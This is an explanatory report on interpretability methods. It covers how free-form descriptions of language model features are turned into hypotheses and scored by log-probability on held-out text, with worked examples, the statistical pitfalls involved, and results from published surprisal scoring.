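# Testing free-form descriptions of language model features by log-probability on held-out text

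## Features, probes and the limits of a fixed label set

A language model predicts text, and as it runs, it converts each passage into long lists of numbers. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers stand for. One approach is to take a single measurable quantity inside the model, called a feature, and describe in ordinary words what seems to make it rise, such as "numbers used as percentages". The researcher then tests the description on text that wasn't used to write it. The test can use log-probability, the usual measure of how well a model predicts a passage. A model given a correct description should predict the passages that activate the feature better than it does without one. Older methods can only give answers from a list of labels that the researcher draws up beforehand.

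### Tokens and log-probability

Before a model processes a passage, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are common words or pieces of words. "Unhelpful" might become "un", "help" and "ful". The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, and a token's log-probability is the logarithm of that probability. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8 and "Lyon" a probability of 0.01 after "The capital of France is", their log-probabilities are about −0.22 and −4.61 in natural logarithms. A log-probability is at most zero, and the closer it is to zero, the better the model predicted the token.

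The probability of a passage is a product with one factor per token, and a product of many small numbers soon becomes too small to work with. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. For three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8, the product is 0.08 and the log-probabilities add up to about −2.53. Longer passages get lower sums because they have more tokens, so researchers usually divide by the number of tokens, which here gives −0.84. A small change in this average can mean a large change in the probability of the passage. If the average rises by 0.1, the geometric mean of the token probabilities grows by about 10.5 per cent, and a 50-token passage becomes about 148 times as probable.

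### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

Each token passes through the model as a vector, often several thousand numbers long. In the standard design, the vector starts as an entry in a lookup table, and each layer adds its output to it. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this design in detail. The numbers the model computes when it runs on a particular text are its activations, unlike its weights, which stay the same whatever the text.

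Some activations belong to neurons, the intermediate values in one part of each layer. In *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, a survey of ways to describe the parts of language models in words, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) count a neuron as having fired when its value is positive. For example, if a neuron's value is 3.1 at the percent sign in "9.6%" and 0 at "Tuesday", it has fired only on the percent sign.

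Single neurons are awkward units of analysis because one neuron often fires on several unrelated kinds of text. The common explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents each concept as a direction (a weighted mixture of activations) and can hold more concepts than it has neurons because the directions can overlap slightly. A direction's strength at a token is its dot product with the token's vector.

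A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that tries to recover such directions. It takes an activation vector x and computes a much longer vector a = σ(xE + b), where E and b are learned weights and σ is a simple non-linear function, typically one that sets negative values to zero. It then rebuilds the input as x̂ = aD + c, with D and c learned as well. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁.

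The squared distance penalises a poor reconstruction. The λ term penalises the total size of the entries in a, which pushes most of them to zero, so a few active units must account for each vector. Every row of D is a direction, and the matching entry of a is its strength. According to Zhang and colleagues, the long vector usually has 16 to 128 times as many entries as the original, or 65,536 to 524,288 units for a model with vectors of 4,096 numbers. One unit in their survey has a direction that raises the model's scores for the output tokens "Food" and "food", and researchers read it as a food feature.

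In this report, neurons, directions and SAE units all count as features because each has a strength that one can measure on any text. Some SAE units never fire, and broad units can absorb narrower ones. An SAE's reconstruction of the model's activations is also never exact, so even a perfect description of an SAE unit describes part of an approximation to the model.

### The classical probe

For years the standard way to find out what a model's activations contain was to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a label from them. The researcher chooses a property, collects text labeled for it, runs the frozen model on that text, and records the activation vectors. The probe then learns a weight matrix W and computes ŷ = softmax(Wz), where z is a recorded vector and ŷ gives a probability for each label in a fixed set. If the probe does well on held-out examples, the property can be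 decoded from the activations.

Probes work very well on properties that suit them. For example, *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on BLiMP, a collection of paired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and tested them on a separate set of synthetic sentences. Accuracy was 0.99 for all six open models in the comparison, which ranged from one to nine billion parameters.

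A probe's accuracy is harder to interpret. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) imagine a probe that recovers grammatical categories with 85 per cent accuracy. Many words nearly always belong to one category, so the probe may be identifying each word and predicting its usual category. Researchers therefore add control tasks to check whether the probe has found structure in the model or has merely learned the task on its own. Even a well-controlled probe shows only that the information is available in the model, which may not use it.

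A description of a feature can suffer from the same gap between presence and use. The limit peculiar to probes, which Shen and colleagues take from an earlier review by Yonatan Belinkov, is that the analysis covers only properties that someone selected in advance. A probe starts with a property, such as part of speech, and is used to look for it in the model. A researcher with an unexplained feature has the opposite problem of finding a property that describes it. A fixed label set can help there too. The researcher can tag a large body of text with every label in the set and see which one best coincides with the feature, though the quality of the answer then depends on which labels the set contains.

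### What a fixed list hides

Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, give an example of a distinction that a fixed label set misses. They ran BERT, an early language model from Google, over news sentences and grouped the vectors from each layer into 1,000 clusters of near neighbours. (A cluster groups whole vectors and a feature is one quantity within them, but the labelling problem is the same.) One cluster held decimal numbers used as percentages, as in "2.4 percent", and another held decimal numbers used in sums of money, as in "2.4 million dollars". The usual list of parts of speech has a single tag for both, "cardinal number", so matching against that list gives the two clusters the same name and loses the difference between them.

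Besides being forced into the nearest label, a feature can match no label at all. Dalvi and colleagues counted a cluster as matching a label when at least 90 per cent of its tokens carried that label. By this rule, 30 per cent of the clusters in BERT's last layer matched some part of speech and 23 per cent matched a pattern of capital letters. Every other list they tried, including semantic tags and the dictionary database WordNet, matched about 10 per cent or fewer. Human annotators, who could write their own labels, judged 243 of 279 randomly chosen clusters (87.1 per cent) meaningful and ended up with 174 different labels. The clusters separated land, sea and flying animals, and soccer players from baseball players, whereas an ordinary name tagger would label every athlete "person".

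The 30 per cent figure is for the best single list, so it overstates the problem. A fairer test would pool the lists. *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues, 2022) did this for seven models with the same 90 per cent rule, and between 27.6 and 56.4 per cent of clusters matched no label. For the version of BERT in the earlier work, the unmatched share was 52.8 per cent. Some of these clusters must be noise, since the annotators could make no sense of about 13 per cent of the clusters they saw. Noise on that scale would account for about a quarter of BERT's unmatched share, though the comparison is rough because the two figures come from different layers. The matches also look better than they are. The highest match rates belong to multilingual models, largely because many of their clusters group words that share a string of letters.

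One remedy is to explain neurons by logical combinations of labels, as Mu and Andreas (2020) did in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*. A neuron in an image model might then be described as "(cat and white) or dog". Combinations can express far more than single labels, but they are still limited to the concepts the labels cover. For example, no combination of part-of-speech tags can express "percentage". La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, call the underlying problem the closed-world assumption. Concepts that were not annotated, or were annotated at a coarser or finer grain, may never appear in an explanation.

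Someone could add "percentage" to the list, but they would first have to know about the distinction, and in the BERT case people learned of it by looking at the clusters.

### Where "open-vocabulary" comes from

The alternative is called "open vocabulary", a term from computer vision. "Vocabulary" here means the set of admissible answers, not a language model's tokens. An object detector trained on COCO, a widely used image collection, could recognise only the 80 kinds of object annotated there, and each new kind required more costly annotation. Image captions offered a way around this limit, because people write them in ordinary language and mention all sorts of things. *Learning to discover and localize visual objects with open vocabulary* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) was among the first papers to learn detection from captions.

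*Towards Open Vocabulary Learning* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) traces the open-vocabulary idea to a slightly earlier scene-labelling system that placed image pixels and word concepts in one shared space. CLIP took the decisive step by learning from image–text pairs to map pictures and phrases into the same space. Users could then type any phrase and see which image regions lay close to it, instead of choosing class names from a fixed list. *A Survey on Open-Vocabulary Detection and Segmentation* (Zhu and Chen, 2023) defines open vocabulary as the ability to classify objects beyond pre-defined categories.

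Wu and colleagues distinguish the open-vocabulary setting from two older ones. An open-set system may answer "unknown" when an object fits no class, but it doesn't name the object. A zero-shot system has to name classes for which it saw no annotated examples, usually using only word embeddings. An open-vocabulary system may also learn from captions and other loosely related text. Benchmarks still score its answers against a finite set of classes, so the term "open" describes what the system will accept and is little guide to how thoroughly it has been tested.

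Work on explaining neurons adopted the term and used it in two ways. In La Rosa and Gilpin's framework, the user writes the list of concepts and may include any concept. Other systems generate their own candidates. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) began with the 1,000 class names of the image collection ImageNet and had a language model propose further concepts over ten rounds. For one neuron, the first labels included "pool table", and the search later found "weightlifting", which activated the neuron more strongly. The language model supplied the best label for an average of 25 per cent of neurons across six networks. Three of these networks had been trained on ImageNet, so the starting list should have suited them well, and the other three on different images. However, the best label was determined by the method's own score, and the search still depended to some extent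 on the starting list. When the starting labels were unrelated to a neuron that responded to graduation clothes, the search never found that concept.

In their survey, Feldhus and Kopf distinguish language model probes with "a fixed set of concepts" from newer work in which one language model writes open-vocabulary descriptions of another's components. The describing model typically receives passages on which a neuron or SAE unit is most active and returns a phrase such as "legal clauses" or "references to the 1980s". The survey doesn't trace the term "open-vocabulary", but it also appears in vision research, including *CoSy* (2024), which Laura Kopf co-wrote and which presents a method for testing "open-vocabulary textual explanations" of neurons in image models.

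### Proposing, making testable, scoring

Allowing any phrase as an answer makes answers harder to check. Labels on a fixed list come with annotated examples, so we can check them by counting, but nobody has annotated a corpus for "decimal numbers that give a percentage". *CoSy* identifies this problem for images and solves it by using an image generator to produce pictures of whatever the explanation mentions, then comparing the neuron's response to them with its response to random natural images.

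Describing a feature and testing the description involves three steps, which papers often do not separate. First, a person or a model proposes a description. Next, the description must be turned into a hypothesis that makes a checkable prediction. For example, "decimal numbers that give a percentage" predicts that the feature will fire on a snippet (a short passage from a corpus) like "profits rose 9.6%" and stay at zero on "a loan of 9.6 billion euros". The hypothesis can also predict that a language model with the description in its prompt will give higher average log-probability to snippets that activate the feature. Finally, scoring compares the prediction with what happens and returns a number.

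Keeping proposal, conversion and scoring apart matters because a problem in any of them can cause a low score. Problems can start with the proposal, as Feldhus and Kopf report that language models often propose descriptions that are too broad, and that a different prompt can produce a different description of the same feature. In Zaigrajew and colleagues' system, a sound description can fail at conversion because the image generator cannot draw an abstract phrase like "weighted axis". A scorer can also lack the knowledge to apply a correct description in a specialist field.

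When a system tries many descriptions and keeps the one with the best score, that score can no longer serve as evidence for the description, because it may partly reflect luck on those particular examples. Scoring therefore needs a held-out corpus, meaning text used neither to write the description nor to select it.

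## How a description becomes a scored hypothesis

The full procedure for getting from a raw corpus to a score has no agreed name, and its parts come from different works. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a complete version. Its sparse autoencoders had up to 262,000 features each, far too many for people to label by hand, so one language model wrote the descriptions and another scored them.

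### From corpus to prompt

A researcher first runs the model over a large body of text, records how strongly the feature fires at each token, and cuts the text into snippets. Some snippets go into a writing set, which is used to draft the description, and the rest are held out for scoring. Keeping all snippets from a document in the same set is safer than assigning each snippet separately, because two passages from one web page often share names, phrases or entire sentences. A description fitted to one passage would then get an easy test on the other.

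A person or a language model writes a description from the writing set. Paulo and colleagues showed their describing model 40 activating snippets of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their activation strengths listed. The choice of snippets affects the description. For one feature, the snippets with the highest activations led to a description of buffers, things that separate or protect. Snippets from its whole activation range led to a looser description that also covered "buff" and "Buffy".

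The next step is to put the description into a prompt template. Paulo and colleagues' log-probability template opens by introducing a description of a text feature and a list of sentences containing it. Several completed cases follow, such as a description of four-digit years with three sentences that mention years. The prompt ends with the description under test, and the snippet follows in the position of the first example sentence.

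Computing the score takes one pass through the scorer, because a language model predicts the next token at every position of its input at once (*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, 2024). The researcher feeds in the prompt and the snippet together, then adds up the log-probabilities of the snippet's tokens. The same work warns that papers often omit such details, even though they can greatly change the results.

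The raw sum is hard to interpret because some snippets are easy to predict whatever precedes them. The researcher therefore scores each snippet again with a baseline description in the same template. Paulo and colleagues use "Various unrelated sentences". Subtracting the baseline score from the original score gives the log-probability gain. When several descriptions compete, their mean score can serve as the baseline instead. *Inferring L1 Backgrounds from L2 English with LLM Token Probabilities* (2026) does this to guess a writer's first language from an English sentence. It scores the sentence after each of nine prefixes, one per candidate language, and subtracts the average, which leaves the ranking unchanged. The paper also splits the score by word to show where in the sentence a candidate gains or loses.

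Finally, the researcher repeats the measurement on non-activating snippets, because a description might raise the probability of almost any text, perhaps by making the prompt look more like ordinary prose than the baseline does. Such a description would show a gain on activating snippets even if it were unrelated to the feature. A description that fits the feature should show a larger gain on activating snippets than on non-activating ones.

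### Three scores

The test can use log-probability in three places. The formulas below use h for the hypothesis (the description in its template), h₀ for the baseline description, and s₁ to sₙ for the activating snippets in the scoring set.

Score A is the average log-probability of the snippets given the hypothesis:

A(h) = (1/n) Σᵢ log p(sᵢ | h).

The corresponding gain is A(h) − A(h₀). One can sum or average the token log-probabilities in each snippet, and the two choices can rank hypotheses differently. Paulo and colleagues call their version surprisal scoring.

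With an empty baseline, the log-probability gain is a case of pointwise V-information, a more general measure from machine learning. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) defines the pointwise V-information of an input x about an output y as the log-probability of y given x minus the log-probability of y given an empty input. Here, x is the description and y is the snippet. The original method fine-tunes one model with the input and another without it, whereas *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly* (2023) obtains both log-probabilities by prompting. A single value is negative when the model predicts y better without the input. In theory, the average over a dataset cannot be negative, because the best available predictor can always ignore the input. With a prompted scorer, however, a misleading description can make the average worse than the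 baseline.

Score B runs the other way. The scorer reads the snippet first, and the researcher measures the log-probability of the description:

B(h) = (1/n) Σᵢ log p(h | sᵢ).

A common variant puts both the snippet and the description in the prompt, asks "Does this snippet fit the description?", and takes the log-probability of "yes". Two good descriptions of the same snippet can then both get a probability close to one. They can't when each description is scored as a continuation of the snippet, because the probabilities of all possible continuations must add up to one.

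Score C doesn't show the description to any model. The researcher uses it to pick out a set F of snippets that fit, then steers the model under study and measures how much their log-probability changes:

C(h) = average over s in F of [log p(s, with steering) − log p(s, without steering)].

Strong steering tends to damage a model's predictions in general, so we should compare the change on snippets that fit the description with the change on those that don't. Suppose steering raises the average log-probability per token from −3.10 to −2.90 on snippets that fit and lowers it from −3.05 to −3.25 on the rest. The difference between the two changes is 0.40 per token in favour of the hypothesis. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) uses a similar score. It subtracts the log-probability of an ill-formed sentence from that of its well-formed partner, then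 recomputes this difference after removing chosen features from one layer.

No formula relates score C to scores A and B, which concern which text goes with a description. Score C concerns what the feature does to the model's output. A feature that fires on "stop" may mainly affect the words after it, so steering may not make "stop" itself more probable.

### A worked example

In a 2024 post, EleutherAI, a research group that works on open language models, illustrated errors in descriptions with a feature that fires on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad, and "stop after don't" is too narrow.

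An example with invented numbers shows how these errors affect score A. Suppose the scoring corpus has 10,000 different snippets, of which 1,000 contain "stop". The feature fires on 100 of these, 60 with "don't stop" and 40 with "won't stop". An ideal scorer spreads 0.9 of its probability evenly over the snippets that fit the description and the remaining 0.1 evenly over all 10,000. The baseline gives every snippet a probability of 1/10,000.

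With the exact description, each of the 100 activating snippets has probability

0.9/100 + 0.1/10,000 = 0.00901,

which is 90.1 times the baseline. The natural logarithm of 90.1 is 4.50, so the gain is 4.50 nats (a nat is the unit of natural logarithms). With "the word stop", the 0.9 has to cover 1,000 snippets. Each activating snippet then has 9.1 times its baseline probability, a gain of 2.21 nats.

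"Stop after don't" assigns the 60 snippets it covers 150.1 times their baseline probability, a gain of 5.01 nats. The 40 snippets with "won't stop" get only a share of the evenly spread 0.1, which is a tenth of their baseline probability, a loss of 2.30 nats. The average gain is 0.6 × 5.01 − 0.4 × 2.30 = 2.09 nats.

The table also includes two simpler measures and a comparison against non-activating snippets. Coverage, usually called recall, is the share of activating snippets that fit the description. Precision is the share of fitting snippets that activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues summarise the gains with AUROC, the probability that a random activating snippet has a larger gain than a random non-activating one, counting ties as half.

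| Description | Coverage | Precision | Gain on activating snippets | AUROC against all non-activating snippets | AUROC against non-activating snippets with "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the word stop" | 1.0 | 0.1 | 2.21 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| "stop after don't or won't" | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "stop after don't" | 0.6 | 1.0 | 2.09 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Coverage alone gives the broad description and the exact one the same perfect score. Score A separates them by 2.29 nats using only activating snippets. Total probability is fixed, so a description that also fits 900 other snippets leaves less probability for the 100 that activate the feature. This penalty for breadth is the main advantage of the likelihood approach, but it depends on the scorer actually shifting probability toward text that fits the description.

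The last two columns show how much the choice of non-activating snippets matters. Only about 9 per cent of random snippets contain "stop", so the broad description scores 0.95 and beats the narrow one. When every comparison snippet contains "stop", the broad description's score drops to chance. Paulo and colleagues point to the same weakness in real corpora, where most features fire on less than 0.1 per cent of the text and random snippets rarely contain the relevant word. They suggest taking harder comparison snippets from features whose directions are close to that of the feature under test.

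The order of the two faulty descriptions also depends on how much probability the scorer spreads over all the snippets. If it spread half instead of a tenth, "stop after don't" would gain 2.38 nats and "the word stop" only 1.70, because missing a snippet would lower the score less. The exact description would still come first, at 3.92 nats.

Gains from different features are not directly comparable, because the maximum gain depends on how often the feature fires. No description of this feature can gain more than ln(10,000/100) = 4.61 nats, and the exact description gets close to this limit. For a feature that fires on one snippet in ten, the limit is 2.30 nats, so even a perfect description of it would score about the same as "the word stop" does for this feature.

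### Why A and B ought to agree

Suppose that a scorer had one consistent joint distribution p(s, h) over snippets and descriptions. The definition of conditional probability then gives

log p(s | h) − log p(s) = log [p(s, h) / (p(s) p(h))] = log p(h | s) − log p(h).

The left side is score A's gain for one snippet and the right side is score B's, and the two remain equal when averaged over snippets. The middle quantity is called pointwise mutual information. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) use the identity in *Surface Form Competition* to correct the scores of multiple-choice answers.

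Here p(s) is the snippet's probability averaged over all descriptions, weighted by how probable each description is. Nobody can compute that average over every possible text, and a baseline description only stands in for it. With h₀ in its place, the identity becomes

log p(s | h) − log p(s | h₀) = log [p(h | s) / p(h₀ | s)] − log [p(h) / p(h₀)].

The gain in score A should equal how much the snippet shifts the log-odds between the description and the baseline. The same argument applies to yes/no questions if p(s | h) is the probability of the snippet given that it fits h.

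The "stop" example fits this exactly. Suppose its three descriptions are the only candidates and start out equally probable. After a "don't stop" snippet, the probabilities are 0.04 for the broad description, 0.36 for the exact one and 0.60 for the narrow one. The narrow description leads because it concentrates its probability on fewer snippets. After a "won't stop" snippet, the probabilities are 0.09, 0.91 and 0.001. Averaging the logarithms over all 100 activating snippets gives −2.94, −0.65 and −3.06. The exact description scores 2.29 nats higher than the broad one, the same margin as under score A.

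Real scorers have no such joint distribution. A language model assigns probabilities to strings in a fixed order. Score A puts the description before the snippet, while score B uses a different template that puts the snippet first. The way the model computes its output doesn't guarantee that the two sets of probabilities match.

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested the second identity on models that had only been pre-trained. In one of their ten categories, the competing statements named a favourite author, such as William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence was a remark like "I prefer reading social observers." They compared the log-likelihood ratio of the evidence with the change in log-odds between the statements, over 6,460 combinations. For a consistent model, plotting one against the other gives a line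 with slope 1. The ten models whose slopes they list, from 0.14 to 14.8 billion parameters, had slopes between 0.30 and 0.48. The two quantities had the same sign 64 to 76 per cent of the time, and the correlation between them generally rose with model size. If feature descriptions behave similarly, the two scores will often favour the same description, but the size of one will be a poor guide to the size of the other. Feature descriptions may not behave this way, since the evidence in the study consisted of short remarks and the models are small by current standards.

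*Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification* (Min, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) compares two ways of classifying texts with GPT-2. One method chose the label with the highest ratio of p(label | text) to the label's probability after an empty input. The other chose the label with the highest p(text | label). If the model's probabilities were consistent and the empty input gave the true prior, the two methods would always choose the same label. On DBPedia, a dataset with 14 topics, their accuracies without examples were 37.6 and 51.4 per cent respectively, so they must have disagreed on at least 13.8 per cent of the texts. Some of the difference may come from the empty input, which only approximates the true prior, and from the paper's correction for label length.

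Newer models are more consistent under some conditions, but those conditions don't fit score A well. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models for the probabilities of related events and checked the answers against basic rules, such as that the probabilities of exclusive and exhaustive outcomes sum to one. In separate conversations, the answers broke the rules in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. Within one conversation, violations fell to 10 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B, but scores A and B need separate prompts. Filbry and colleagues also found that, on problems with a closed-form solution, models updated their probabilities poorly without reasoning and almost exactly with it. A scorer can reason before answering a yes/no question, but score A doesn't allow this because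 it reads off the probabilities of a snippet that is already written.

Even a scorer that makes no careless errors could break the symmetry, because its abilities are limited. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) starts with an encrypted message, which contains a lot of information about an opponent's plans that a reader without the key cannot use. It measures only the information that a given class of predictors can extract. Ordinary mutual information is the same in both directions, but usable information is not, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes. A scorer may easily recognise that a passage is about maritime insurance but be unable to use the phrase "maritime insurance" to predict the passage's exact words. Score B would then show a clear gain and score A a small one.

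### Short and common descriptions

Score B favors short descriptions made of common words, and its gain removes this bias. Under a consistent distribution, the average of log p(h | s) equals the gain plus log p(h), the log-probability of the description before the scorer receives any snippet. The log p(h) term can be much larger in magnitude than the gain. Each added token lowers it, and rare words lower it more than common ones.

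Suppose the scorer gives "the word stop" a prior log-probability of −8 over three tokens and "the word stop after don't or won't" −24 over nine. Adding the gains from the example gives a raw score B of −5.79 for the broad description and −19.50 for the exact one. The broad description scores more than 13 nats higher, even though the exact one's gain on the snippets is 2.29 nats larger.

A common remedy is to divide the log-probability by the number of tokens. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) does this in one of its comparison methods, ranking a fixed set of candidate phrases by mean log-probability per token. In the example, dividing gives −1.93 for the broad description and −2.17 for the exact one, so the broad one still wins. Both have the same prior per token, so length alone no longer counts against the longer description. But dividing also reduces the gain from the evidence,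 from 4.50 nats to 0.50 per token for the exact description and from 2.21 to 0.74 for the broad one. Subtracting the prior instead gives 4.50 for the exact description and 2.21 for the broad one, which is the right order.

Common wording can raise a description's score regardless of its length. Holtzman and colleagues describe a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The correct option is "Whirlpool bath", but a language model gives much of its probability to "Bathtub", which isn't listed. Probability is divided among all the wordings of an idea, so when there are many, each gets little, and rare ones get the least. This especially affects free-form descriptions, since almost any of them has dozens of paraphrases. Yes/no questions avoid this problem, but a scorer may favor "yes" in general, so they need a baseline too, such as the same question about unrelated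 snippets.

Subtracting the prior requires an estimate of it, and Holtzman and colleagues found that a model's estimates of unconditional probabilities "vary wildly". They got steadier values by measuring each answer's probability after a short neutral lead-in from the same task, such as "because" for a question about causes. For descriptions, the equivalent would be the score B template with no snippet. With the largest GPT-3 model, their correction raised accuracy on a set of school science questions from 33.2 to 58.0 per cent, while averaging over tokens reached 43.8. On a task about choosing the right continuation of a passage, averaging scored 77.2 and the prior correction 53.5. The prior correction is better justified in theory, but these results are a reason to report the uncorrected score beside it.

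### Sums, averages and the weight of evidence

Score A also has a Bayesian reading. Take two descriptions, h₁ and h₂, and suppose that the snippets are independent of each other once the hypothesis is fixed. By Bayes' rule, each snippet multiplies the odds between the descriptions by the ratio of its two likelihoods. In logarithms,

log [p(h₁ | s₁, …, sₙ) / p(h₂ | s₁, …, sₙ)] = log [p(h₁) / p(h₂)] + Σᵢ [log p(sᵢ | h₁) − log p(sᵢ | h₂)].

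The sum on the right is the logarithm of the Bayes factor, which measures how strongly the snippets support one description over the other. The baseline cancels because it is the same for both.

Score A divides this sum by n, which preserves its sign but not its size. In the "stop" example, each activating snippet favours the exact description over the broad one by 2.29 nats, or odds of 9.9 to 1. Ten such snippets together favour it by about nine billion to one. The average is 2.29 nats in both cases, so a reader who sees only the average cannot tell whether it comes from one snippet or ten.

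Dividing by length loses more, because a gain of 4.50 nats becomes 0.14 per token in a 32-token snippet and 0.014 in a 320-token one, although the evidence is equally strong. The ranking of hypotheses stays the same if the researcher adds up the log-probabilities of all the snippets and divides once by the total number of tokens, since every hypothesis gets the same divisor. Averaging within each snippet and then across snippets can reverse the ranking. Suppose h₁ is better by 2 nats on a 10-token snippet and h₂ is better by 5 nats on a 100-token snippet. h₂ has the higher total by 3 nats, but h₁ has the higher average, because it leads by 0.20 nats per token on the first snippet and trails by only 0.05 on the second.

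Averages are still worth reporting because they allow comparison between features with different numbers of snippets. They also aren't meant to be read as odds, which is an advantage when the assumptions behind the Bayes factor fail. Snippets from one website are not independent, and p(s | h) depends on the scorer's biases and the wording of the template as well as the hypothesis. Summing a small systematic error over a thousand snippets gives enormous, meaningless odds.

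### Standard errors and the best of many

The average gain depends on which snippets were sampled. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, the standard deviation of the gains across snippets divided by √n. To compare two descriptions, it is best to take the difference between their gains on each snippet and compute the standard error of those differences. This removes the variation caused by some snippets being harder to predict than others. If several snippets come from one document, it is safer to treat each document, rather than each snippet, as one observation.

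The two faulty descriptions of the "stop" feature show why the step is necessary. "The word stop" scores 0.12 nats higher than "stop after don't" on average, which over 100 snippets adds up to 12.3 nats, a Bayes factor of about 210,000 to 1. But it scores 2.80 nats lower on every "don't stop" snippet and 4.51 nats higher on every "won't stop" snippet, so the difference has a standard deviation of 3.58 nats and its mean has a standard error of 0.36. If the 100 snippets are a sample from a larger corpus, the result could easily have gone the other way, since replacing two "won't stop" snippets with "don't stop" ones would have reversed it. It would take about 3,400 activating snippets for a gap of 0.12 nats to be twice its standard error.

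The huge Bayes factor and the large standard error are both correct. The Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses account for these particular snippets, and it can be extreme even when both are wrong. The standard error estimates how much the result would vary with other snippets, which is usually what a researcher wants to know. The exact description leads the narrow one by 2.42 nats, with the same standard error of 0.36, and no plausible resampling of the snippets would erase that lead.

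Standard errors assume that the researcher chose the description before seeing the scores, but current systems often use scores to choose it. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes an agent that generates several hypotheses for an SAE feature, ranks them on seven measures, and refines the better ones in further rounds. Such a search can find descriptions that a single attempt would miss, but it also favours descriptions that scored well by chance.

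Suppose 50 useless descriptions each have a true gain of zero and a standard error of 0.1 nats. If their errors are independent, the best of them will show a gain of about 0.22 nats on average, and there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one will pass a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level. In practice, all the descriptions are scored on the same snippets, so their errors are partly shared and the best score is inflated less. Some inflation remains, and it grows with the number of descriptions tested.

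A fresh test set removes this selection bias. The corpus is split into three parts, one for writing descriptions, one for choosing among them, and one for scoring the winner once. On the third part, the best of the 50 useless descriptions again has an expected gain of zero, and its standard error correctly measures the uncertainty in its score. This works only if nobody revises the description after seeing the final score, since a revision turns the test set into another selection set. The agent's instructions require it to keep a running count of the hypotheses it has tested. Readers can use that count to judge how much luck may have contributed to a result, but it can't replace a test on text that wasn't used in the search.

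Fresh text is scarce for rare features. Paulo and colleagues recorded activations over ten million tokens. In their 131,000-feature SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, an average of 30 per cent of the features in each layer fired no more than 200 times. Splitting the activations equally three ways leaves such a feature with fewer than 70 for its final score, and often far fewer, so a researcher has to run the model over much more text or accept a wide margin of error.

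## Evidence from the likelihood of text

Surprisal scoring, one of several scores that Paulo and colleagues introduced for descriptions of SAE features, is the closest published form of score A. They illustrate it with the snippet "Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski had his boss". A language model should assign this snippet a higher probability after a description about American football positions than after "Sentences about dogs".

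### Surprisal scoring

The scorer in the first version was the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. A base model hasn't had the extra training that turns a model into a chat assistant. It suits the job because it continues documents, and the prompt reads like a document. The prompt's worked examples include topics, such as banking and conspiracy theories about the Antichrist, and surface patterns, such as the word "The" at the start of a sentence.

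For each feature, Paulo and colleagues took 100 random non-activating snippets and 100 activating ones, ten from each tenth of the feature's activation distribution, so that weak activations counted as much as strong ones. They measured the scorer's loss (the negative log-probability) on every snippet, once with the description and once with the baseline. The feature's score is the AUROC of the reduction in loss from the baseline to the description, so a useless description scores about 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

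Because this score uses only the order of the gains, a description that raises the log-probability of every activating snippet by 0.1 nats and leaves the others unchanged scores 1, and so does one that raises it by 5 nats. This makes it easier to compare features with different firing rates than it is with average gains. But ignoring the size of the gain also removes much of the penalty for overly broad descriptions, which is how "the word stop" could reach 0.95 against random snippets. The score is also fairly noisy. With 100 snippets on each side, a score of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.04 by a standard approximation, so a small difference between two descriptions is little evidence that one is better.

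Scoring one description this way takes 400 passes through the scorer, none of which generates text. Paulo and colleagues say that generation is the main bottleneck in scoring, and that surprisal scoring needs less compute than simulation, the older method in which a model predicts the feature's activation at every token. A second description of the same feature needs only 200 more passes, since the researcher can reuse the baseline losses. The scorer must return log-probabilities for its input, which in practice favours open models.

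### Agreement with other scores

There is no answer key for feature descriptions, so Paulo and colleagues compared their scores with one another, using 800 descriptions of features from an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. Surprisal had a rank correlation of 0.79 with embedding scoring, which compares a vector for the description with a vector for each snippet. Its correlation with detection, where a model judges whether each snippet fits the description, was 0.62. It was only 0.30 with fuzzing, where a model judges whether the right tokens are marked, and 0.15 with simulation. (An earlier run on 600 features put this last figure at 0.20.)

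The weak agreement between surprisal and simulation is more likely to come from differences in what the scores measure than from noise. Surprisal, embedding and detection assess a snippet as a whole, while fuzzing and simulation depend on which tokens the feature fires on, so a description can do well on one group and poorly on the other if it gets only the topic or only the tokens right. Surprisal correlates closely with embedding, and simulation correlates closely with fuzzing, at 0.75, so neither surprisal nor simulation can be mostly noise. On a subset of 100 features, replacing the simulating model with the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised simulation's correlation with surprisal only from 0.02 to 0.10.

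Paulo and colleagues used fuzzing, detection and embedding, rather than surprisal, as their main scores for comparing ways of writing descriptions. They call these three scores quick to compute and easy to interpret. The choice is reasonable because surprisal scores correlate highly with embedding scores, and their embedding model had only 400 million parameters, compared with 70 billion for the surprisal scorer.

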